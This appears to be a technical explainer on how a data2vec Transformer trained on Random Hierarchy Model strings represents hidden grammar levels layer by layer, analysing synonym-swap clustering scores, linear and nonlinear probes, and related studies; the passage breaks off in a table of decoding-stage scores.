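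S is 1 when synonym swaps move the layer as much as generic swaps, and 0 when they do not move it, so 1 − S is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is positive whenever synonyms lie closer together than unrelated strings, which fits the description of C_ℓ. This makes 1 − S the natural reading of the score, especially as Favero and Wyart also took part in the earlier work. But other formulas fit the description too. For example, dividing the difference between the two movements by their sum gives 0 and 1 in the same cases, but (2.0 − 0.6)/(2.0 + 0.6) = 0.54 in the example.

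Favero and colleagues used the same ratio for their diffusion models under the name "relative sensitivity", and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) repeats it. Unlike the original, their version uses pre-activations, a layer's values before it applies its nonlinear function. Their swap also resets the choice of rule, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues pick one of the m − 1 other synonyms, so the original tuple can't return.

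Where the score is measured matters because a purely linear step usually can't merge synonyms properly. For this reason, Cagnetta and colleagues focused on the second layer of their networks when they studied the lowest level. In the small grammar, a linear step assigns each pair the sum of one number for its first token and one for its second. If 00 and 12 get the same sum, and likewise 01 and 20, and 11 and 22, then the pairs of B and the pairs of C must all get the same sum too, so the step can't merge synonyms without also merging B with C.

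Such a step would still have C₁ = 1, as long as it separates A from the other two. A score of 1 therefore means that synonyms coincide, but some different parents may also coincide.

### How the scores at different levels are linked

A swap at level ℓ also redraws everything below that level. The definition therefore implies that C₁, C₂ and so on do not isolate what a layer has learned about the corresponding level, although Korchinski and colleagues do not say this explicitly.

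If a layer depends only on latents at level ℓ and above, its activations don't change under a swap at any level j ≤ ℓ, because the swap keeps all of those latents. So C_j = 1 for every j from 1 to ℓ. In the 16-token language, a layer that represents only the four level-2 latents has C₁ = C₂ = 1. But one can't fully recover the level-1 latents from it, because it doesn't record which of the six possible level-1 pairs each level-2 latent produced. A high C₁ therefore doesn't distinguish a layer that represents level 1 from one that represents only higher levels.

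If the score uses squared distances and the swap draws its rules freely, the link between levels has an exact form. Two independent draws from the same distribution lie, on average, at a squared distance of twice its variance. A string and its swapped version are two independent draws from the group of strings that share all latents from level ℓ upwards. Two unrelated strings are independent draws from the whole language. The factor of two cancels, and so

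S = (average variance within groups) / (total variance), and C_ℓ = 1 − S = (variance between groups) / (total variance).

C_ℓ is thus the share of the layer's variance that the latents at levels ℓ and above account for. It lies between 0 and 1. For any one layer, C₁ ≥ C₂ ≥ C₃ ≥ C₄, because swaps at higher levels keep fewer latents fixed, which makes the groups larger.

The differences between successive scores show how much each level contributes to a layer's variance. Suppose a layer scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 at levels 1 to 4. Then 10% of its variance comes from the choice of tokens given the level-1 latents, 20% from the choice of level-1 latents given the level-2 latents, 50% from the choice of level-2 latents given the level-3 latents, and 20% from the choice of level-3 latents given the root. The identity of the root contributes nothing. The layer therefore mainly represents level 2,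 although its highest score is at level 1.

### The score of a layer that clusters nothing

A swap that draws from all m rules sometimes picks the original one, so even a layer with no clustering gets a positive score. For example, a layer might store each pair of tokens separately and give all 96 legal pairs equally distant vectors. A level-1 swap then returns the original pair with probability 1/m, which leaves the vector in place, and otherwise moves the vector the full distance. The average squared movement is therefore (1 − 1/m) times the full squared distance. Two unrelated strings nearly always have different pairs at the same position, so the generic movement is close to the full squared distance, and the score is about 1 − (1 − 1/m) = 1/m.

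For m = 6 this is 0.17, or 0.16 after accounting for the 1-in-96 chance that two unrelated strings share a pair at a given position. In the small grammar, where m is 2 and some pairs are more common than others, the same kind of layer would score 0.38.

The effect remains even though the whole string almost always changes. A swap at level 1 re-expands eight latents, and the chance that all eight return to their original pairs is about 1 in 1.7 million. But on average 1.3 of the eight pairs stay the same, and squared distances add up over the pairs.

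The effect is smaller at higher levels. After a swap at level 2, a visible pair returns reliably only if the level-2 latent and the level-1 latent above the pair both draw their old rules again, which happens with probability 1/m². The approximate scores below are calculated from the definition, not measured. They assume idealised layers in the experimental language (m = 6), squared distances and free draws.

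| The layer represents only | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Level-1 latents | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Level-2 latents | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Level-3 latents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

If the swap has to choose a different rule, as in Cagnetta and colleagues' definition, all the values below 1 fall to roughly 0. They can even be slightly negative, because unrelated strings sometimes agree by chance while the swap forces a change. For a layer that keeps the pairs separate, a simple formula converts one version of C₁ into the other:

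C₁ (free draws) = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × C₁ (original excluded).

With m = 6, a score of 0 becomes 0.17, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.58, and a score of 1 stays at 1. The choice matters most when clustering is weak, because a score of 0.15 may reflect a real effect under one option and no effect under the other.

Korchinski and colleagues don't make clear which version they used. They write that the swap "resamples" the rules, which suggests free draws. But they also report that the scores start from zero when the network has seen few strings, and that the root-level score stays near zero in every layer. These results fit better with a swap that excludes the original rule, since free draws should lift C₁ to about 0.17 in a network that has learned nothing.

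This evidence is only suggestive, because the baseline also depends on how much a layer mixes information from different positions. The layer with separate pairs is one extreme. The other is a layer whose vectors all change completely whenever any token changes. That layer would score about 0 even with free draws, because a swap nearly always changes some token. A real encoder will be somewhere between the two, so the safest baseline is the score of the same encoder before training, with the same kind of swap and the same distance.

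### Other choices that affect the number

Squaring the distances leaves the endpoints unchanged but raises the scores in between. If synonym swaps always move a layer 30% as far as generic swaps, the plain distance gives a score of 0.70 and the squared distance gives 0.91. In the example with the string 1220, the distance and the type of swap together produce four different scores from the same layer:

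| | Free draws | Original pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Each latent in the small grammar has only two expansions, so if the original pairs are excluded, the swap can only produce 0001. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers make the same choices, such as whether to exclude the original pairs. Comparisons between layers or levels within one experiment are safer because the same choices apply throughout.

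How one handles positions can matter even more. One can compare the encoder's 16 vectors position by position or first average them into one vector for the whole string. Korchinski and colleagues averaged the vectors for their probes but don't say whether they did the same for the clustering score.

Suppose, for example, that each position's vector is the sum of two parts with equal variance. One part is a local detail that a level-1 swap redraws independently at each position, and the other depends only on the level-3 latent above that position. Comparing squared distances position by position gives C₁ = 0.50. Averaging over the string first divides the variance of the local details by 16, but divides the variance of the other part by only 2, because the string has just two level-3 latents. The score rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/16) = 0.89, although the encoder is the same.

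Averaging also hides the order of the tokens. The strings 0112 and 2011 in the small grammar both come from r2 and contain the same four tokens. If a layer stored only the tokens, without their positions, the two averages would be identical even though the layer contained no information about r2.

Another choice is whether to normalise the vectors. A common scale factor cancels in the score, but normalising each vector separately can change it. If the pairs 00 and 12 lead to vectors that point in the same direction, but one is three times as long as the other, the raw vectors are far apart and the normalised ones coincide. Both measurements make sense for this encoder. Each block normalises its input before attention and the feed-forward network process it, so neither operation receives the vector's length. But the block adds their results to the unnormalised vector and passes the sum on.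 Raw distances also give more weight to any direction in which the numbers are unusually large.

Korchinski and colleagues measured the hidden representation after a block, which presumably includes both the incoming vector and what the block added to it. If a block adds a perfectly clustered part to an unclustered token vector of equal variance, C₁ is only a little above one half, even though the added part alone would score 1. An intermediate score can therefore mean that the layer clustered the synonyms imperfectly, or that it clustered them well but also kept the original tokens. The second case is less likely in an ordinary convolutional network, where each layer replaces the numbers it receives.

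Finally, the encoder can process the strings with or without masks. Korchinski and colleagues don't specify which they used for the score. Complete strings are the simpler choice. With 15% masking, about 2% of the pairs have both tokens masked, and swapping such a pair at level 1 doesn't change the input. In about a quarter of the pairs, one token is masked and only the other can change visibly. Both effects reduce the movement under synonym swaps, but masks also reduce the movement under generic swaps, so the net effect on the score isn't obvious. Any masks should be at the same positions in the original and swapped strings, because moving a mask would also move the vectors. Dropout, which randomly sets 10% of certain activations to zero during training, should be off during the measurement. Otherwise two runs on the same string would give different vectors, and no layer could reach a score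 of 1.

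## At which layer each hidden level first appears

In the trained data2vec encoder, synonyms of the lowest hidden level cluster at the very start of the network, and those of each successive level first cluster one layer later. Korchinski and colleagues computed the clustering score for every layer and every level, using the eight-layer Transformer and the 16-token language described above, with m = 6. A full run, with 512 strings per update, processes about 134 million strings, or roughly 39,000 times v·m³, so the scores come from an amply trained network.

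### The scores layer by layer

| Level | Latents per string | First layer that clusters synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (root) | 1 | none, the score stays near zero |

Level ℓ first shows clustering at layer ℓ − 1. In the middle layers, the clustering scores are positive at all three levels below the root. The clustering of low-level latents gets stronger with depth up to layer 2.

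Part of this order follows from the definition of the score. With squared distances and free draws, C₁ ≥ C₂ ≥ C₃ in any layer, so level 2 could not have appeared before level 1. All three levels could still have appeared at the same layer, but the measurement shows they did not.

Korchinski and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of clustering, which is safe if the swap excludes the original rule. If the swap can draw the original rule again, a layer that represented only the level-1 latents would already score 0.17 at level 2, so the sign of clustering there would be a score clearly above 0.17.

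### What "layer 0" means

Korchinski and colleagues don't define layer 0. It could be the token vectors before the first block or, if they count blocks from zero, the first block.

The token vectors can't merge synonyms, because at that stage each vector depends on only one token and its position. In their 2023 paper on the RHM, Cagnetta and colleagues count the conditions a linear step must meet to ignore synonym swaps. It must assign the same value to all m expansions of each parent, which makes v × (m − 1) conditions, but it has only v × s adjustable weights for each value it computes. In the data2vec language, that is 80 conditions on 32 weights. In general, the only solutions left are useless ones that give every pair the same value.

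C₁ can still be slightly positive at layer 0. If all 16 tokens had equally distant vectors, a free-draw swap would give a C₁ of about 0.16, because it sometimes puts the same token back. Training could raise this further by moving tokens that often share a parent closer together. A positive score at layer 0 is therefore not enough to show that the first hidden level appears there.

The second reading is more likely because, in their other clustering experiment, Korchinski and colleagues measured all three levels "after the third block". If they count from zero, the third block is layer 2, which is the first layer that clusters level 3 and so the natural place to measure all three. On this reading, level 1 first appears after block 1, level 2 after block 2 and level 3 after block 3. Block numbers below start from one.

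### Why one block per level is plausible but not inevitable

One block contains the operations needed to move up one level. In the first block, attention can bring information about the second token of a pair to the position of the first. The feed-forward network can then give similar vectors to the six pairs that come from the same parent. In the second block, attention can bring in information about the neighbouring level-1 latent, and the feed-forward network can give similar vectors to synonymous pairs of level-1 latents. The third block can repeat this for level 3.

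The network doesn't have to work this way, since attention can reach all 16 positions in the first block. For example, the first block could identify level-2 latents by recognising every legal group of four tokens. There are 16 × 6³ = 3,456 such groups, and the feed-forward network has 8,192 hidden units. This looks unrealistic for level 3, where the block would have to recognise 16 × 6⁷, or about 4.5 million, groups of eight tokens.

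There are 56 ways to assign three levels to eight blocks in ascending order with no two levels in the same block. The encoder has the earliest of these, with level 1 in block 1, level 2 in block 2 and level 3 in block 3. The training objective doesn't directly reward forming level 3 by block 3, because its target averages blocks 5 to 8 of the teacher. The phase argument doesn't predict this either, because it concerns which level the network learns first, not where in the network that level appears.

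### Why the root score stays near zero

The root is different because unlabelled strings don't show which top-level pairs share a root, as the clustering algorithm showed. In the small grammar, r1 produces AB and AC, and r3 produces CC and BB. If r1 produced AB and CC instead, and r3 produced AC and BB, the language would still contain the same 24 strings with the same probabilities, so no one could tell the two grammars apart from any amount of unlabelled text.

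In the data2vec language, the root rules divide 96 pairs of level-3 latents into 16 groups of six. There are about 10⁹¹ ways to do this, and all of them generate the same unlabelled data. Nothing in the data would therefore lead the network to put the six pairs of one root closer together than any other six pairs.

Korchinski and colleagues write that all layers "remain invariant" to the root level. They must mean that the score doesn't rise, because a layer whose vectors stayed the same under root-level swaps would score 1.

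The root score is also a check on the method. The network can't have learned the root, so a high score would have pointed to a fault in the measurement, such as a swap that leaves too much of the string unchanged.

### How the scores change with the amount of data

In a second experiment, Korchinski and colleagues varied the number of training strings and measured C₁, C₂ and C₃ after the third block, for languages with different values of m. All three scores were close to zero with few strings and rose as the number of strings grew. For larger m, it took more strings to raise the scores. When they divided the number of strings by v·m³, the curves for different values of m coincided at each of the three levels.

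The level-3 curve is the most informative because the predictions for latent and token targets differ most there (v·m³ against v·m⁵), while at level 1 they are the same. Also, if C₁ and C₂ can't be lower than C₃, a rise in C₃ means that both are at least as high.

Korchinski and colleagues don't state whether the network was trained on new strings at every update or reused a fixed collection. If the strings were new, the scores also reflect the number of updates. For m = 6, v·m³ is 3,456 strings, which would be fewer than seven updates. No network of this size could learn the grammar that quickly, so the scores must actually rise at a large multiple of v·m³, and that multiple may reflect training speed as much as the information in the data. The runs with a fixed collection of strings gave the same scaling for predicting the root, so a pure effect of training time is less likely for the clustering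 scores too.

Because this experiment covers only the third block, it can't show whether the layer of first appearance depends on the amount of data. Level 3 might first appear after block 5 when there are few strings, and after block 3 when there are more. Testing this would require measuring every layer at every amount of data.

### The same order in supervised convolutional networks

Cagnetta and colleagues had made such a measurement in their 2023 paper, but on convolutional networks that learned to predict the root from labelled strings. They averaged their results over ten random grammars with L = 3, s = 2 and v = m = 8. Using the synonymic sensitivity S, they found that invariance to swaps at level ℓ appeared from layer ℓ + 1 onwards.

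| Level | data2vec Transformer | Supervised convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | after block 1 | from layer 2 |
| 2 | after block 2 | from layer 3 |
| 3 | after block 3 | from layer 4, the output (level 3 is the root here) |
| 4 | never (root) | the language has only three levels |

The one-layer difference probably comes from how people count layers. Each convolutional layer here has one linear step, followed by a nonlinear function except at the output. The first layer can separate the pairs from each other, but merging the synonyms requires the second layer's linear step. A Transformer block's feed-forward network has two linear steps with a nonlinear function between them, so a single block can do both.

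The order is less surprising in the convolutional network than in the Transformer. Each convolutional filter covers two neighbouring positions without overlap, so a unit in the first layer receives two tokens, one in the second receives four, and one in the third receives all eight. A level-2 latent spans four tokens, so no unit before the second layer can identify one. The Transformer has no such restriction, so its layer order results more from training than from architecture.

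The two experiments also use different sources of information. With v = m = 8 and s = 2, all 64 pairs are legal (f = 1), so data2vec could learn nothing from the unlabelled strings. The convolutional networks learned from the labels instead, which is also why they became invariant to the root's synonyms.

### Order in depth, in data and in time

In the convolutional networks, all levels became invariant at about the same training-set size, but at different layers. The first layer at which a level appears therefore doesn't show how much data the network needed to learn it. The sizes match because the lowest level is the hardest to learn from labels, since the visible pairs are furthest from the root. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, learning it takes about v·m^L strings when there are v classes. Once a network has learned the level-1 latents, it can treat them as a shorter string from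 a language with one level fewer, which takes m times fewer strings to learn. The network therefore already has enough data to learn all the higher levels.

The table shows the results of this argument for the data2vec language, next to the earlier estimates for the two objectives that need no labels. Each entry is approximately how many strings are needed to learn a level when the lower levels are known, ignoring constant factors.

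| Level | Predicting the root from labels | Predicting own latents | Predicting visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,736 | 3,456 | 3,456 |
| 2 | 3,456 | 3,456 | 20,736 |
| 3 | 576 | 3,456 | 124,416 |
| 4 (root) | 96 | impossible | impossible |

When a network is trained with labels, enough data to learn level 1 is also enough to learn all the other levels. This is the reverse of the token-level case. All three columns are consistent with the same order of layers.

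Even if a dataset is large enough for all levels, the network may learn them one after another during a single run. The phase argument predicts that data2vec learns the lowest level first, but Korchinski and colleagues tracked this directly only in their stacked network. They published no such curves over training for data2vec with a fixed collection of strings. Ren and colleagues trained their convolutional network one layer at a time, so it learned the levels in order of depth by design.

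A Transformer that predicts only the last token learns the levels one after another. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer Transformer this way on strings with L = 4, v = 24 and m = 6, and followed its last layer during training. They changed the input in two ways. One replaced a single hidden symbol with a random one, which also changed all the tokens below it. The other kept the symbol and redrew only its expansion, like a synonym swap for one latent. They measured how similar the layer's vectors were before and after each change.

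When the loss first dropped, the last layer depended almost entirely on the token just before the one it had to predict. Later, replacing hidden symbols began to change the layer's vectors, first for low-level symbols and then for higher ones. Redrawing a symbol's expansion also changed them at first, but this mostly stopped after each transition. This suggests that the layer came to represent the symbol regardless of which synonym expressed it.

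For these Transformers, the theory predicts that each further level needs m² times as many strings as the one before, which gives about 7,000, 250,000 and 9 million in this language. Because every update used new strings, the experiment can't separate the order in which levels appear with more training from the order in which they appear with more data. It also tracked only the last layer, so it doesn't show in which layer each level first appeared.

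### How far other studies support the layer order

The layer-by-layer result for data2vec comes from one architecture and one value of m. Korchinski and colleagues don't report how many networks they measured or how much the scores varied, though their curves for predicting the root are averages over three runs.

They also don't report layer-by-layer scores for the Transformer they trained with masked language modelling, so we can't tell whether the order depends on predicting latents. It may not, since the supervised convolutional networks show a similar order. A deeper language would help test whether the encoder uses one block per level. If it does, then with L = 6, level 5 should first appear after block 5.

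As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the layer measurement. Korchinski and colleagues discuss a related study from May 2026, in which Ariane Delrocq and three co-authors trained a model called CLAPP on RHM strings. CLAPP learns by predicting its own representations, without sending an error signal back through the whole network. But the language in that study allowed every possible tuple, so the strings alone contained no usable structure. The model learned the hierarchy from an added signal indicating whether two inputs belonged to the same class, and the amount of data it needed grew as m^L, as in supervised learning. We therefore can't infer from its success whether data2vec's layer order holds more widely.

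*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes one of the main simplifications of the RHM. In its grammars, a symbol can expand into two or three symbols with equal probability, so a string with four levels has between 16 and 81 tokens. A learner has to work out which tokens belong together, and the same group of tokens can have more than one possible parent. Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks and Transformers to predict the root from labelled strings. The amount of data both needed grew as predicted by an algorithm that clusters tuples one level at a time. This supports the idea of learning by clustering in a more realistic language, but the result is about how much data is needed, not about the layers of data2vec.

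Measuring the layers of data2vec on such grammars would require some changes. Parley and colleagues estimate that whole strings usually have only one possible root if the fraction of legal tuples is below about 3/8. The data2vec language is at this value (6/16), so it would need fewer rules per symbol. A synonym swap could also replace a pair with a triple and shift all later tokens, so one could no longer compare the vectors position by position. One block per level might not be enough, because the encoder would also have to determine where each latent begins and ends.

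## What probes can read from each layer

A layer with a low clustering score keeps synonyms apart, but its vectors may still contain enough information to identify the hidden symbol that produced them. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's vectors and predicts a variable whose true value they know. Because a probe needs labels but no swapped strings, it would also work on Parley and colleagues' grammars, where swapping a pair for a triple shifts all later tokens.

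### How to train a probe

To find out whether a layer contains the level-1 latent above the first token, for example, one can proceed as follows:

1. Generate strings from the grammar and record the hidden symbols behind each one.
2. Run the strings through the trained encoder without changing its weights, and store the layer's vector at the first position.
3. Train the probe to predict the recorded symbol from that vector, usually with the cross-entropy loss.
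4. On new strings, count how often the probe gives its highest score to the right symbol.

With 16 roughly equally common symbols, guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%. An accuracy of 100% means that the vector determines the symbol and that the probe has learned to extract it. Values in between are harder to interpret, because the vector may contain only part of the information, or the probe may be too simple to extract all of it.

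Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that a probe is mathematically an ordinary supervised classifier, but its purpose is to show what the vectors already contain rather than to predict as well as possible. A more powerful classifier is therefore not always a better probe, because it may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the vectors.

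A linear probe can compute little on its own. For each possible symbol, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adds a constant, then predicts the symbol with the highest result. A probe with a hidden layer first computes intermediate values and passes them through a nonlinear function, so it can respond to combinations of entries. Korchinski and colleagues trained both kinds of probe for 2,000 steps on vectors from their data2vec encoder. Their linear probe has about 33,000 adjustable numbers, while their probe with a hidden layer has 4,096 intermediate values and about 8.5 million adjustable numbers.

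If a linear probe can read a latent from a layer, the next layer could also read it with a weighted sum. If only a probe with a hidden layer succeeds, the layer may contain just the information needed to compute the latent, such as the two tokens of a pair, and the probe itself may have learned which parent belongs to which pair.

Even a linear probe can sometimes find a latent that the layer hasn't formed. Suppose a layer stores the two tokens of a pair from the small grammar in separate entries and nothing else. The following weights detect the parent A:

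| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Second position | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The sum is 1 for 00 and 12, which come from A, and −1 for the other four legal pairs. Similar weights exist for B and C, so a linear probe would reach 100% accuracy even on a layer that has computed nothing. A linear step can't merge the synonyms properly, but the probe only has to give the right parent the highest score, not give synonyms equal values. Suitable weights may not exist in the data2vec language, where each parent has six synonyms, but the example shows why probe accuracies need a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

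### Hidden symbols in the teacher's target

Korchinski and colleagues used linear probes to test assumption A1, that data2vec's target carries the latents the encoder has already learned. The phase argument depends on this assumption, which isn't obviously true because latents that form in the first three blocks must still be present in blocks 5 to 8 and after the averaging.

The probes predicted the latents at levels 2, 3 and 4 from the teacher's target, for languages with different values of m and different numbers of training strings. At each level, the accuracy curves for different m coincided when plotted against the number of strings divided by v·m³. The latents therefore become readable from the target at the same data scale at which synonyms start to cluster after the third block.

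These probe results are good evidence for the form of A1, because a linear probe can succeed only if the target has a component that varies linearly with the latent, as A1 assumes. The level-2 probe is the most relevant, because in a language with four levels, the phase argument requires the target to carry levels 1 and 2, from which the student learns levels 2 and 3. The evidence on timing is weaker. A1 applies throughout training, so each latent should enter the target soon after the encoder has learned it, but curves plotted against the number of strings can't show that order.

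The probe can predict the root (level 4) even though the root's clustering score stays near zero in every layer, because the probe, unlike the encoder, is trained with labels. Suppose the target contains a separate code for each of the 96 legal pairs of level-3 latents. The six pairs that belong to one root are then as far apart as any other six, so the clustering score is about zero. The probe can still learn from the labels which six codes belong together and give them all a high weight for that root. Its accuracy shows that the target contains the information needed to work out the root, but the network need not have grouped strings by root.

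Another possible explanation is the numbering of the levels. If level 4 is the root, it is a little odd to probe levels 2 to 4 and skip level 1, where learning begins. In the 2023 numbering, which counts the tokens as level 1, levels 2 to 4 would be the three levels below the root, and there would be no conflict. However, the clustering scores published alongside these probes use the newer numbering, in which level 4 is the root.

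### Ancestor probes in an encoder trained on masked tokens

Korchinski and colleagues report no probes of individual layers. In the closest study of that kind, *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues trained encoders with masked language modelling on a language that also has a fixed tree with four levels above the tokens.

| | data2vec study | Ancestor-probe study |
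|---|---|---|
| Tokens per string | 16 | 16 |
| Symbols per level | 16 | 4 |
| Rules per symbol | 6, equally likely | 4, with unequal probabilities |
| Legal pairs | 96 of 256 | all 16 |
| Rules at different levels | drawn separately | the same |
| Encoder layers | 8 | 4 |
| Numbers per vector | 2,048 | 128 |
| Training target | teacher's vectors | masked token |

All pairs are legal, but the rules have unequal probabilities, so some strings are more common than others. Tokens are therefore still correlated, and an encoder can learn from these correlations.

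During training, the encoder predicted one masked token per string. Its accuracy rose in steps as it learned correlations first within small blocks of tokens and then within larger ones. By the end, its predicted probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation, an exact algorithm that uses the known rules to compute the probability of every hidden or masked symbol. This match shows that the encoder had learned the language, which makes it a good subject for probing.

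Garnier-Brun and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a separate probe for each combination of encoder layer and ancestor level. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units. It took the vector at a single position and predicted that token's ancestor at the chosen level, anywhere from its parent to the root. The same probe served all 16 positions. They trained the probes on 16,384 labelled strings for 100 passes.

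Probe accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level that matched the layer and fell for higher ancestors. In the numbering used for data2vec, probes can read level 1 from layer 1, levels 1 and 2 from layer 2, and so on up to the root in layer 4. The clustering scores in data2vec show the same order, but the encoder probed here never had to predict its own representations. Predicting latents therefore probably doesn't cause the order, although the two studies used different languages and different measurements.

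A probe with a hidden layer could in principle have reconstructed the ancestors itself. Garnier-Brun and colleagues considered this possibility in detail, and their main argument against it is that each probe receives input from only one position. In the small grammar, for example, no single token identifies its parent, so accurate prediction requires information about the other tokens under the same ancestor. Only the encoder's attention could have brought that information to the probed position.

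All probes for a given ancestor level had the same design and were trained on the same labelled strings. If the probes had computed the ancestors themselves, they should have been about equally accurate on every layer. Their accuracy differed greatly between layers, so the differences must come from the layers.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Accuracy dropped somewhat, because such a probe can't fully separate information about the symbol from information about positions it wasn't trained on. But the ancestors still became readable in the same order.

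In another comparison, the encoder was trained on "filtered" strings, in which the rules operated normally only below a chosen level. The symbols at that level depended on the root but were otherwise independent of one another, which removed the pair structure above. When structure was intact only within blocks of four tokens, probes could accurately predict ancestors up to level 2 from the encoder's last layer. With intact blocks of two, they could accurately predict only the parents. The probes received labels for the complete hierarchy in both cases, so labels and a hidden layer were not enough to recover the higher ancestors.

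These arguments are more convincing for high levels than for level 1. Layer 1 might only place the two tokens of a pair side by side, and a probe with 64 hidden units could still learn which of the four parents each of the 16 pairs has. At level 3, a token's ancestor depends on a group of eight tokens. The labelled strings contain at most 32,768 of the 65,536 possible groups, so a probe could not have memorised them all. To predict level 3 accurately on new strings, it would have to carry out several steps of parsing with about 8,500 adjustable numbers. More plausibly, the encoder had already done most of the parsing.

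The match between layers and levels may also depend on the choice of four layers for a four-level language. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a four-layer Transformer by hand for this setting. It could do the exact calculation with only 28 numbers per vector, moving up one level per layer. Masked language modelling doesn't force a trained network to use this solution, but the probe results are compatible with it. When the team trained encoders to predict the root from labels, three layers did nearly as well as four, and only the one-layer encoder needed far more data. A Transformer can therefore handle more than one level per layer when it has to. The data2vec encoder had eight blocks but still used one per level.

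### Earlier probes on less regular grammars

Two studies from 2023 had already probed Transformers trained on artificial grammars with trees of varying shape. Zhao and colleagues generated text from a grammar fitted to English sentences and trained encoders on it with masked language modelling. This text has English-like syntax but no meaning, so a probe can't infer the tree from word meanings. The probes predicted how the depth of the common ancestor changes from one pair of neighbouring words to the next, and the researchers built trees from these predictions. They rated each tree with an F1 score, which combines the share of true phrases that the tree contains with the share of the tree's phrases that are true.

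For a 12-layer encoder, a linear probe reached 71.3 and a probe with 16 hidden units reached 73.7, both on the best layer. An exact parser given the grammar reached 81.6, while probes on the token vectors below the first layer stayed under 41. The encoder had learned much of the tree structure, mostly in a form that a linear probe could use.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the same encoder layer by layer on real English sentences. The linear probe predicted the change in depth correctly in 61% of cases from the token vectors, 76% after layer 1 and 80% after layer 4. Accuracy hardly changed after that. These results don't show whether lower levels of the tree appear before higher ones, because the probe predicts a property of the whole tree. Finding such an order requires a separate label for each level, as in the ancestor probes.

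Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, did use separate labels. Their grammars produce strings of up to 729 tokens, and the local context often allows several possible parents. A single vector may not contain all ancestors of its token, so their linear probes combined vectors from many positions, with weights that depended only on the positions. On most of the grammars, these probes recovered the ancestors almost perfectly from the last layer of GPT models, which learn by predicting the next token. They also located the ends of the groups that each hidden symbol produces. Both kinds of information appeared gradually across the layers.

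On the hardest grammar, the probe's accuracy for the symbols just below the root depended strongly on the model. It was about 94% with two GPT variants that use relative positions and 77.5% with DeBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on masked tokens. With a randomly weighted GPT, it was 68.6%, with only three possible symbols at each level. DeBERTa therefore beat the random model by only nine points, compared with about 25 for the two GPT variants. For the lowest hidden symbols, accuracy was 100% with all the trained models.

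Allen-Zhu and Li attribute DeBERTa's weakness to the masked-token task, since a model can often infer a missing token from perhaps 20 neighbours without working out the whole tree. The strings in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' study have only 16 tokens, which may be one reason their masked encoder represented the tree up to the root.

### When a probe and the clustering score disagree

A probe and the clustering score can give very different results for the same layer. Suppose a layer represents each pair of tokens by the vector

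a × (code of the parent) + b × (code of the particular pair).

There is one code for each of the 16 possible parents and one for each of the 96 legal pairs. All codes have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. A synonym swap that picks a different pair from the same parent changes only the pair's code, so the squared distance between the old and new vectors is 2b². A swap to an unrelated pair with another parent changes both codes, and the squared distance is 2a² + 2b². The clustering score is therefore

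C₁ = 1 − 2b²/(2a² + 2b²) = a²/(a² + b²).

A linear probe can recover the parent by measuring how far the vector extends along each parent's code. The result is *a* for the right parent and 0 for all others, so the probe is always correct if *a* is positive. It can identify the pair in the same way if *b* is positive.

| a | b | Clustering score C₁ | Best accuracy for the parent | Best accuracy for the synonym |
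|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 17% |

With a = 1 and b = 3, synonyms are almost as far apart as unrelated pairs, but a probe can read the parent perfectly. With a = 3 and b = 1, the score is 0.9, and a probe can still identify exactly which synonym occurred. If the swap could also return the original pair, the scores in these two cases would be 0.25 and 0.92.

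The case a = 0 resembles the root in data2vec. The layer has no code for the parent, but each pair has only one parent, so a probe with labels can recover the parent by adding up the codes of its six pairs. The layer has discarded the choice of synonym only when b = 0. The best guess among the six equally likely synonyms is then right 17% of the time.

The reverse disagreement also occurs. A layer that represents only higher levels has C₁ = 1, but if it stores only the root of the small grammar, no probe can predict the right-hand parent with more than 50% accuracy, because each root allows two equally likely symbols in that position.

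A probe therefore tests whether someone with labels can recover a latent from the layer. The clustering score measures how much the layer's vectors depend on latents at that level and above, relative to the choices below. Real vectors also contain other variation, and a probe fails if a is too small to stand out from it. The clustering score depends on the size of a relative to b, even when both are easy to read.

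This difference also affects how strongly the target probes support the phase argument. If a level-2 latent enters the target with a = 1 alongside other content with b = 3, a probe can read it perfectly even though the latent accounts for only a tenth of the target's variance. Predicting the latent would then reduce the student's loss only slightly, and the student might take longer to learn it.

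For the same reason, the clustering score can fall from one layer to the next without the network losing the latent, for example if the code for the parent stays the same while the code for the particular synonym grows.

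## Whether late layers return to low-level features

In the data2vec encoder, level 3 first appears after block 3, which leaves five more blocks. These could keep the high-level latents or return to features closer to the tokens. Korchinski and colleagues suggest that something like a return happens, with late layers again carrying lower-level features that middle layers had abstracted away. They call this an inversion. The evidence for it is much weaker than for the order in which the levels first appear.

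### What a decoding stage would look like in the scores

Imagine an encoder for the 16-token language in which each layer represents the latents of one level and nothing else. It moves up to level 3 and then back down to the tokens. If the synonym swap excludes the original rule, the clustering scores are roughly as follows:

| Stage | The layer represents only | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
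| Way up | Level-1 latents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
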